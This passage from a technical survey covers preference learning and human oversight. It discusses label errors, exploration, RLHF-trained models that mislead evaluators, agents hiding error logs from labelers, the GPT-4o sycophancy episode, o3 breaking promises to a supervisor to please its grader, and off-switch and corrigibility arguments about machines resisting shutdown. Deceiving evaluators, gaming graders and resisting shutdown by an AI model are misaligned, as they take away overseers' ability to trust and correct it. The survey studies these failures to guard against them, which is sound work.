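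3. The system sorts the pairs by this gap and finds two sharp bends in the curve. It trusts the labels above the upper bend, and treats those below the lower bend as suspect.
4. If a gap is at least as far below zero as the upper bend is above it, the system reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the suspect pairs nearest that cutoff.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, which count several times each, and on the AI labels that still look reliable. The cycle then repeats.

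The researchers ran this process on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to relabel the rest. Human labels covered 6% of HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, and 7% of the Reddit summaries. The table shows how often DPO models trained on each set of labels beat the models they started from, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
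|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with people labeling a random 6–7% | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human | 55.7 | 60.2 |

RLTHF beats all-human labeling here, but the researchers altered the human labels first. They trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed the 20% to 25% that conflicted with its predictions. This makes the labels easier for a reward model to learn, which probably favors RLTHF because it uses a reward model to find errors. It also removes much of the inconsistency that a developer would get from real labelers.

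The method looks for labels that don't fit the overall pattern, so it can miss errors that the AI judge makes consistently. If GPT-4o consistently prefers padded answers, the reward model learns to do the same. Those pairs then get large positive reward gaps, and their labels go into the next round of training. RLTHF does have people check some of the confident labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. This check can reveal a judge that misunderstands the task, but it can easily miss a mistake that affects 1% of pairs.

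### Checking consistent answers

CoAct, from Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), is designed to catch some confident errors. It uses mathematics and physics questions, each with one correct answer. The model being trained writes eight answers to each question. The most common answer becomes the chosen response, and the least common becomes the rejected one.

In each round, an oracle, a source the method treats as always right, checks 300 of these pairs. Half are the pairs with the least consistent answers. The other half come from questions the model answered consistently, and the system picks those whose internal representations are furthest from those of questions the oracle has already confirmed.

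In the last round with Llama 3 8B, 83% to 87% of the consistent pairs that this distance rule picked were wrong. Picking the least consistent pairs from the same group gave error rates of 70% to 74%. The rule needs a supply of verified examples, and Xu, Parmar and colleagues tested it only on questions with objective answers.

People supplied none of the labels in the CoAct experiments. The oracle, GPT-5 with access to the reference answers, labeled about 17% to 35% of the training pairs in each round. With the oracle's labels alone, Llama solved 36.4% of grade-school math problems. Adding the model's own consistent labels raised this to 41.2%, and adding new questions written by the model raised it to 43.6%. On competition problems, the model's own labels added only 0.2 points. The other methods had the same number of oracle labels, so the results don't show how CoAct compares with all-human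 or all-AI labeling.

The CoAct paper also estimates that if a fraction ε of AI labels are wrong at random, each one carries at most (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a correct label. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, the judge's 900 remaining labels have a 15% error rate, so together they would carry at most as much information as 441 correct ones. The formula doesn't cover systematic errors, which can make extra labels harmful.

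### Second opinions and random audits

A developer could ask other judges to check the confident labels, but judges, like ensemble members, can share errors. Suppose a label has an 80% chance of being correct, and each judge approves correct labels 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time. If the judges err independently, approval from two of them raises the chance to 97%. If they share a bias that makes them approve this kind of wrong label 90% of the time too, the chance stays at 80% no matter how many approve.

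Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a system can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if it assumes that checks are independent. Their method tracks whether the label is correct and whether a shared bias is present, then decides whether to accept the label, get another check, request a fresh label or send the case to arbitration. Where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, tracking the two together gave an expected loss about 5% lower than tracking them separately.

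In a random audit, the developer draws a random sample of the comparisons that would otherwise keep the judge's label, regardless of any model's confidence. People then label the sample without seeing the judge's choices. In the example, auditing 100 of the 500 most confident comparisons would find about 8 errors. Using those 100 human labels on the least confident comparisons would correct 45 errors, so an audit is a poor way to fix individual labels.

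The audit is useful because it reveals patterns in the judge's errors. If several of the 8 errors involve padded answers, the developer can rewrite the judge's instructions or send all such comparisons to people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* guides the judge more directly by drawing on similar comparisons that people have already labeled. Rare patterns need larger audits. A sample of 100 pairs has a 37% chance of missing an error that affects 1% of pairs, and it takes about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing that error at least once.

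Human labels can also correct the judge's averages. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses them to estimate the judge's rate of agreement with people separately for pairs where people prefer one model's response and pairs where they prefer the other's. Suppose a judge picks the longer response in 60% of all pairs. It picks the longer response in 90% of the pairs where people prefer it, and in 30% of the pairs where people prefer the shorter one. People must then prefer the longer response in 50% of all pairs, because 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models are more fragile, because the judge's error rates may differ from one model to another.

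Audits also have to continue during training, because the policy's responses change. Jung and colleagues' thresholds still met their targets when the responses came from models outside the calibration data. But Shi and colleagues recalibrated confidence on pooled data and found it was still off by 14 to 18 points within individual datasets. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier studies of judge confidence did not test whether a calibration fitted on one task transfers to another.

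## What happens when people misjudge the outputs that exploration finds

Audits of AI judges treat the human label as the standard. The theorems about exploration also rely on human labels, allowing mistakes on individual comparisons but assuming that people favor the better response over many comparisons. If people consistently overrate some kind of response, exploration will find it sooner, and each new label will make the learner more confident in the mistake.

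### Whether recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one

Xie and colleagues are hopeful about exploration because they think people can often check a proof or program they could not have written. A model that keeps proposing new answers for people to label could then gradually go beyond what people can do themselves. Asghari and colleagues also want more exploration, but they expect responses to become too hard for people to compare as they grow more complex.

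Checking an answer can be too hard for a labeler with a few minutes per comparison, even if it is easier than writing one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to choose the right answer from two. The readers had the passage that the question was about, which was roughly 5,000 tokens long, and a model's argument for one of the answers. Even before the model went through RLHF, they were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases, misjudged 31% of the programs.

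The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. People can therefore recognize the right answer, but they may not be able to under labeling conditions. Reading a 5,000-token passage once takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace.

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty may make the labeler's task even harder. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, a prompt asks for the main reason behind a 1933 US order on gold. The variance rule picked two responses that give the same reason, one supported by background on the Depression and the other by a quotation from the article, so the labeler has to judge the explanations. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) describes a trade-off. Choices close to a person's point of indifference are probably the hardest to make, but a learner needs to see them to identify the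 person's preferences exactly.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose labelers pick the better of two responses 60% of the time and err independently. A single label is wrong 40% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 labels is wrong only about 2% of the time. Now suppose a shared weakness leads them to pick the worse response 60% of the time. The majority vote is then wrong about 98% of the time, and collecting more labels makes it less accurate.

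A slight preference shared by labelers can have a large effect on the policy. If labelers prefer a flattering answer to an equally good plain one 55% of the time, the fitted reward gap is 0.2. If the reference policy flatters the user in 20% of its responses, the best policy under the fitted reward does so in 65% of them when β = 0.1, and in nearly all of them when β = 0.02. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward and then to a more biased policy. It notes that earlier evidence was mostly observational and often could not separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

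Labelers' biases may also come from their condition while they work, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) identifies as a source of error. The paper cites research on classifiers in which bias amplification did not consistently rise or fall with dataset size, so adding data is not a reliable fix.

### A response that looks better than it is

Suppose Response A has a true reward of 0.3, but labelers judge its reward to be 0.8. Response B has a true reward of 0.6, which labelers judge correctly. If labelers judged both rewards correctly, they would prefer A in 43% of comparisons. Because they overrate A, they prefer it in 55%.

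B's reward is already known. The reference policy seldom produces A, so the learner's range for A's reward starts at −1 to 2. The table shows the 95% range for A's reward after different numbers of comparisons with B, assuming exactly 55% of the labels favor A.

| Comparisons of A with B | Range for A | Optimistic choice | Pessimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 2 | A | B |
| 100 | 0.41 to 1.19 | A | B |
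| 1,000 | 0.68 to 0.92 | A | A |
| 10,000 | 0.76 to 0.84 | A | A |

At first, a pessimistic method correctly avoids A, but only because it has little data on A. An optimistic method generates A and sends it to labelers. After about 400 comparisons, the low end of A's range rises above 0.6, and a pessimistic method would choose A as well. Each response then provides only half the value that B would have provided. A passive learner would probably have kept writing B, because labelers would seldom have seen A.

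The learner's uncertainty estimate does not reveal the error. The true reward of 0.3 already lies outside the range after 100 comparisons, and the range keeps shrinking around the wrong value. An ensemble trained on the same labels would have the same error.

### Why a wider search finds larger judging errors

This example involves a single misjudged response, but an explorer searches many responses and keeps the ones that labelers rate highly, which favors responses that people overrate.

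This selection effect is stronger for unfamiliar responses if people judge them less accurately. The table describes the response that looks best in a pool of 100 familiar responses and in a pool of 100 unfamiliar ones. In both pools, true rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Judging errors also average 0, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for familiar responses and 2 for unfamiliar ones.

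| Pool | Apparent reward | True reward | Judging error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The best-looking unfamiliar response appears twice as good as the best-looking familiar one but is only half as good. A learner that searched both pools would nearly always choose the unfamiliar response. This happens without any bias against familiar responses, since people's errors average zero in both pools.

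A wider search within the unfamiliar pool still helps a little. Going from 10 responses to 1,000 raises the true reward of the best-looking response from 0.7 to 1.4, while the error in judging that response rises from 2.8 to 5.8. If extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution, a wider search can lower the true reward instead.

Afrin and Shihab bound the loss from this kind of selection. Their bound also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors on each new response average zero regardless of those scores. A policy that learns from its labels what impresses people is likely to break that condition.

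Selection can also strengthen a trait that labelers do not care about. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a policy whose better responses tended to contain a bias, though annotators had no preference for the bias itself. Choosing the best of 16 samples instead of taking one raised the share of biased responses from 20% to 60%, and training with PPO or DPO raised it to 100%. The starting policy was built to have this correlation, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

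### Whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches models to exploit labelers' weaknesses. They trained Llama-2-7B on the reading questions with two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such questions. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, because their human evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

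People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version of the model had produced each one. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before / after | Wrong answers accepted, before / after |
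|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' actual correctness. After it, the reading model made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, a program that passed 27% of the benchmark's tests misled people, while one that passed 58% failed the first test they tried.

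The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard on the programs written after RLHF, spending 558 seconds on average compared with 540 before RLHF. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems with that paper's training setup. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy, which left 86% to 88% of questions without enough information to answer. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. Because of these two problems, the policy could not learn to answer correctly.

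Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage and switched to Llama 3.1 with chain-of-thought prompting. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the new model but again withheld the text missing from the original setup, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended partly on the choice of model.

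They did not repeat the human study or retrain the coding model. The coding setup has milder versions of the same problem, since it cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. The human judgments are still good evidence that models can learn to produce wrong answers that people accept. But the size of the effect is probably weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the model has the information it needs and can often earn a high reward by answering correctly.

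### Labelers who see only part of what happened

Even when a labeling system works as intended, people who rate an AI agent may see its final report but not the websites it read or the commands it ran. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study labelers who see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and choose the response with the higher expected reward under that belief.

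They prove that ordinary RLHF then learns how good the behavior looks, even with unlimited comparisons. If the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best, training produces at least one of two faults:

- deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better partly because people overestimate it more
- overjustification, where the policy gives up some true reward so that people underestimate it less.

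The result assumes the same events always produce the same observations. The reasoning also applies to DPO, because DPO's implicit reward fits the same labels.

In one example, an agent installs software, and the labeler reads a log of its work. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and not attempting one is worth 0. The labeler gives a visible error −5. If the log shows nothing, and the labeler thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, the labeler's estimate is −0.5. Hiding the error therefore raises the apparent reward by 4.5 points without improving the outcome.

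More suspicious labelers would reduce that incentive, but suspicion can also make the agent's outputs worse. In a second example, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds. If labelers doubt that a silent log means success, the agent learns to print long logs that the labelers do not want to read.

Exploration cannot solve this problem by finding more behaviors to compare, because the proof already assumes unlimited comparisons. Exploration could also lead an agent to the error-hiding command sooner. Lang and colleagues tested their predictions only in small simulated problems with a simulated labeler, and did not measure how often language models learn these faults.

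### The GPT-4o update and models that follow their grader

People's approval can mislead a developer, as an update to GPT-4o showed. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several training changes that may have contributed. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

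Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new model in a test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, then began to withdraw it three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

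The user test could not reveal the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal: whether people liked the answers. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The episode did not involve an exploration bonus. Chandna and colleagues also point out that feedback from users differs from comparisons made by paid annotators. Users have more reason to reward answers that please them.

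A model may also learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other's swapped what the grader rewards and what leadership wants.

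Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to complete its coding task.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken if grader rewards completion | Promise broken if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless preferences about coding style on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the pull toward the grader's preference grew during training, though the growth was weaker and less certain on some tasks. Behavior in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

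The grader in these documents is an automated scorer, so the experiment does not measure how models treat human labelers. But if a model generalizes this tendency to people, it could look for answers that labelers wrongly approve of, even if training gives no bonus for uncertain responses.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared how often labelers err under optimistic and passive data collection. Most tests of optimism and active selection use a reward model or an AI judge in place of people. Li and colleagues, for example, used only public or synthetic data and recruited no new human participants.

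Researchers also have not directly measured how human error changes with novelty. Jung and colleagues found that people agreed with the majority less often on comparisons where AI judges were unsure, but agreement does not show who was right. According to *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025), researchers have rarely studied wrong labels in active learning, even for ordinary classification.

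*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) provides indirect evidence from simulations. Its best active method kept its advantage over random questions when noise affected only a person's final answer, but lost most of it when noise affected how the person valued the options. If unfamiliar responses leave people unsure of what they value, active selection may help less than tests with a Bradley-Terry simulator suggest.

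A direct test would use tasks with checkable answers and give both methods the same number of human labels. Researchers could then count how often people preferred a wrong answer under each method and how often the final models produced such answers.

### When exploration corrects mistakes instead

People can misjudge responses even without exploration, because an offline policy can also exploit errors in its reward model. Some of those errors come from biases that labelers share, and training can exaggerate them. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, it exaggerated a bias toward lists.

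An optimistic bonus is designed to overestimate uncertain rewards, as Chen and colleagues note, and labels correct the overestimate if people judge the new responses well. Labeling replaces the reward model's error with the labelers' error, so it helps when the labelers' error is smaller. In the example with Responses A and B, labels bring the estimate for A to 0.8. This improves the estimate if the reward model had put it at 2.0, but worsens it if the model had put it at 0.4, which is close to the true value.

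Exploration should therefore be safest where people or programs can check answers reliably. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, two models had to work out how far someone walked. The one trained offline made an algebra mistake and concluded that none of the listed answers was correct. The one trained with exploration reached the right answer, 50 km, in two short steps. Almost any labeler could tell that the second response was better.

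Automatic checks also miss some errors. In Wen and colleagues' coding experiment, the reward came from running programs on only the two simplest tests for each problem. Exploration with such a reward would favor any program that passes both tests, even if it fails on harder inputs.

### Correcting for unreliable labels

Noise-robust losses usually assume that a share ε of labels is flipped at random. If the true preference rate is p, the observed rate is ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and a developer who knows ε can solve for p. This works for random errors, which pull every observed rate toward 50% but do not reverse the order of two responses if ε is below one half.

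The same correction makes a shared error worse. In the example, 55% of labels favor Response A. If the developer assumes that 10% of labels are random flips, the corrected rate is 56%, and the estimated reward of A rises from 0.80 to 0.85, even further from its true reward of 0.3.

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each labeler is and weight their labels by that reliability. Suppose one labeler is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The best weights are the log-odds of being right, which are 2.2 for the first labeler and 0.4 for each of the others, so the first labeler outvotes the other two. But if the developer estimates reliability from agreement alone, a labeler who notices a flaw that everyone else misses will look unreliable.

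Lang and colleagues instead model labelers' beliefs about events they cannot see. In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the labelers' beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the labels did not fully determine the reward. In the fourth case, several reward functions fit the labels equally well, and the learned policy still hid errors. They also construct a case where some reward functions that fit the labels lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

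The method requires knowing the labelers' beliefs, which may differ from person to person. Small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the reward, provided that the labels would determine the reward if the beliefs were known exactly.

### Giving labelers more time, information and help

A developer can also improve the judgments by having people with more time or expertise label a sample of the responses that exploration favors most. The untimed readers who set the correct answers in Wen and colleagues' study, and the expert testers who had doubts about GPT-4o, show why this could help. But Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' ability, so their results do not show how much expertise reduces the errors. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgments based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information.

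Expert labels contain errors too, and Afrin and Shihab show how these can distort an audit. Suppose a developer measures several evaluators' errors by subtracting an expert's score from each of theirs. Any mistake in the expert's score then appears in all the differences. If the evaluators' errors are independent and the expert's errors have the same variance as theirs, the measured errors will have a correlation of 0.5 instead of zero. Using two independent sources of truth, such as an expert and a program that checks answers, removes this distortion on average.

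AI systems could help people examine responses that are too complex to judge unaided. Asghari and colleagues propose that a model explain why one response is better and that a person check the explanation. They also point to debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. AI systems could also break a task into smaller parts, write test cases or point out flaws. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such methods have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

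Such help can introduce new errors. The reading model in Wen and colleagues' experiment also gave people an argument for its answer, and after RLHF these arguments led people to accept more wrong answers. Seeing an AI model's wrong answers may also have misled people in Shi and colleagues' tests. Debate has an advantage over a single explanation because the opposing system can win by pointing out invented evidence, but this still depends on the opponent finding the flaw and the person understanding the objection.

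Developers could also try to detect misleading answers from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues trained such a detector on a model that other researchers had built to write flawed code. It worked well on that model but did little better than chance on the model Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF. A detector that has passed tests only on models built to deceive may therefore miss errors that arise during ordinary preference training.

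## Whether asking people when uncertain amounts to deference

A system defers to people when it lets their judgment decide what it does, even if its own estimate favors something else. Preference training with human queries partly fits this description. The system sends people the comparisons it is unsure about, and their labels change the reward estimate, which then changes the policy. Developers don't give the system a fixed definition of a good answer, and apart from the penalty for leaving the reference policy, little in the training objective counteracts the labels.

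Two mathematical models also support calling this deference. In both, a machine defers to people because it is uncertain, and its reasons for deferring resemble the formulas used to choose comparisons for labeling. The models differ from preference training mainly in the effect of the person's answer.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It is considering an action worth U to the person, and it has three options:

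- act at once and bypass the person, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational person allows the action only if U is at least zero. Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. Compared with the better of the other two options, the value of deferring is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

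This is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is above or below zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, by the philosopher Sven Neth (2025), works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of its value to her is spread evenly from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. Alice would approve 60% of the time, and the bookings she approved would be worth 30 on average, so deferring to her is worth 18.

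In the table, the average stays at 10 while the range narrows. For a range from 10 − w to 10 + w, with w at least 10, the value of deferring is (w − 10)²/(4w).

| Range for the booking's value | Chance that Alice refuses | Expected result of deferring | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 30 | 25% | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| −2 to 22 | 8% | 10.08 | 0.08 |
| 0 to 20 | 0% | 10 | 0 |

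In the last row, Rob is still unsure how much Alice would like the hotel, but her answer could no longer change the decision. Rob is then indifferent between asking and booking without asking, so any small penalty for asking makes booking the better choice. If interrupting Alice carries a 1-point penalty, Rob stops asking once the range has narrowed to about −8.6 to 28.6, although she would still refuse 23% of the time.

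Preference training algorithms can stop querying people for the same reason. For example, Ji and colleagues' theoretical algorithm does not query the labeler when a label could not change the algorithm's choice.

The off-switch result also needs a person who chooses well. If Rob is certain that the booking is worth 10 and expects Alice to refuse by mistake 5% of the time, deferring is worth only 9.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They model an imperfect person with the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry formula. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², deferring pays when

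σ² · (average slope of the person's curve) > |μ| · (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

A robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is very uncertain, and less when it has a strong expectation or the person is erratic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. An ordinary reward model doesn't represent uncertainty because it gives only a single score.

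Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants.

### An agent that hands over to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that combines pessimism with requests for help. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and of how a mentor, who may be a person, behaves. All values lie between 0 and 1. Each step works as follows.

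1. The agent keeps its most probable world-models until together they exceed a set share of the total probability, such as 95%.
2. It finds the plan with the best worst-case value among those models. Call this value Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and computes how well the mentor would do. Call this value X.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example evenly between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, the agent follows its own plan.

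If X is 0.8, the agent hands over 30% of the time when its worst-case value is 0.2, but only 5% of the time when that value rises to 0.7.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking approaches zero. They also prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never cause an unprecedented kind of event before the mentor does. The designers don't have to define the event in advance. But the calculations are intractable, and the proofs assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the models the agent considers.

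The mentor chooses actions instead of judging the agent's, which avoids part of the problem of misled labelers. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person watching an agent may not recognize a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but would be unlikely to take that sequence by accident when choosing the actions.

Later models use simpler rules for asking. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks whenever its situation is far from any it has already asked about. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) requires the rate of queries to fall to zero, because the agent should become self-sufficient. So in this literature, an agent can ask less over time and still be deferential.

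### What a label decides

The table compares preference training with the two formal models.

| | Preference training | Off-switch game | Mentor agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a question | a rule in the training code | the robot's own uncertainty | the agent's own worst-case estimate |
| What the answer does | adds one data point | allows or stops the action | chooses the action |
| When questions stop | the estimate is confident or the budget runs out | an answer could not improve the result | gradually, as the worst case catches up with the mentor |

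In preference training, the algorithm queries people, while the language model only writes the candidate responses and receives the updates. Nothing teaches the model to check with a person before acting, and the queries end when training does, so even a model trained with many queries may never ask a user a question. In an assistance game, the framework behind the off-switch game, the assistant is uncertain about the user's goal while it acts. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents this as an advantage over RLHF.

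A label also provides information without handing over the decision. Neth shows how far these can come apart. Suppose Rob's range for the booking is −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, deferring is worth

40.5 − 41ε,

which falls below 40 once ε exceeds 1.2%. At ε = 2%, Rob should book without asking. If Rob could instead hear Alice's answer and then decide freely, listening would do no harm. But after a refusal, Rob would still estimate the booking's value at about 2.8 and go ahead.

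Preference training treats labels in this second way. How much a label changes the estimate depends on all the other labels, and the system can end up favoring a response that a particular labeler rejected. This is often sensible when labels are noisy. Neth accepts that overruling Alice can be rational, but objects that the outcome then depends on Rob's prior beliefs. Developers may find it as hard to specify a correct prior as a correct reward.

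The system also picks the questions. A labeler who receives the two broken programs, D and E, can say which is better, but cannot use the label to say that the model should never write either one. Labelers also cannot raise a problem with a response when the system has little uncertainty about it. For instance, if labelers consistently overrate a response, a rule based on uncertainty stops selecting it once they have given enough labels.

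Finally, labelers do not control deployment. In the off-switch game, a single refusal from the human stops the robot, but if every labeler rejected a response, the developer could still release a model that writes it. The people at OpenAI who decided to release the flattering GPT-4o update were not the expert testers who had doubts about it.

### The fully updated deference objection

A machine that defers only because it is uncertain has a reason to stop deferring once it has learned enough. This is the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts a debate about it between Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

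Suppose a machine believes that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. A correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so guessing is worth 0.5. The machine assigns a value of 0.6 to people switching it off and pursuing their own goals, so it prefers being switched off to guessing. But it could also resist being switched off, find out which item people want, and then make it, for a value of 1. Expecting to find out is enough to make the machine resist before it has done so.

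Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In their game, the off switch is the only source of information about the person's utility. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide.

How bad this would be depends on what the machine ends up learning. If it learns people's true preferences, its refusal to stop may serve them well. If people want neither paperclips nor staples, no evidence can lead the machine to the right answer, because that answer isn't among the ones it considers.

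Russell replies that such a failure requires a prior that gives the true preferences zero probability. He argues that even a learned goal that is 0.1% off would probably leave people far better off than their own unaided efforts. He also treats "keep observing" as an action, so unless the machine is certain that observing is harmless, it has a reason to let people refuse that too.

Yudkowsky answers that a machine can stop asking while still uncertain, if it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain. He also holds that every learning rule anyone can now write down would settle on something far from human values. A more sympathetic participant in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* doesn't find the objection compelling, but agrees that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is information left to gain.

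*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* identifies the central question as whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that people cannot correct. Preference training gives Yudkowsky's view some support, because shared labeling errors do lead reward models to make confident mistakes. The consequences are milder, though, because an acquisition rule cannot resist shutdown, and a developer can stop the run, collect different data or start again. For preference training, the objection mainly means that uncertainty about the reward keeps people involved only for a limited time.

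### When information cannot correct the system

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a programming error can remove a machine's reason to obey. In the example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the machine value the risky action at 2 or 54 instead.

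The faulty machine always takes the risky action, since both 2 and 54 are better than 1. In 5% of all cases this loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the game's expected value is negative whatever instructions the person gives. A shutdown button does not help, because an instruction to shut down only reveals which of the two cases the machine is in, and it continues in both.

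Carey then hard-codes the machine to obey the button. The person can order the safe action and press the button if the machine disobeys. This yields 1 point from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty machine will avoid the situation where the button works if it can. Rewarding shutdown heavily makes even the working machine switch itself off. Giving the machine exactly the reward it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly raises it.

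Carey therefore recommends a small override module, simple enough for developers to verify, that still works when the rest of the system is wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove it.

Preference training has a similar weakness. If a reward model gives nearly the same embedding to a correct program and a subtly broken one, a label that lowers the broken program's score also lowers the correct one's.

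One reply is to start with a prior broad enough to include the truth, so that the off-switch theorem applies. Carey objects that reasoning over every possible set of values is intractable, and that each approximation can introduce its own errors. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent reliably shuts down on request under four conditions, including that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows everything the person observes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead modifies a goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. This works for any goal, whereas the off-switch result requires an agent that is already trying to maximize human utility.

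### What optimism, pessimism and queries leave to people

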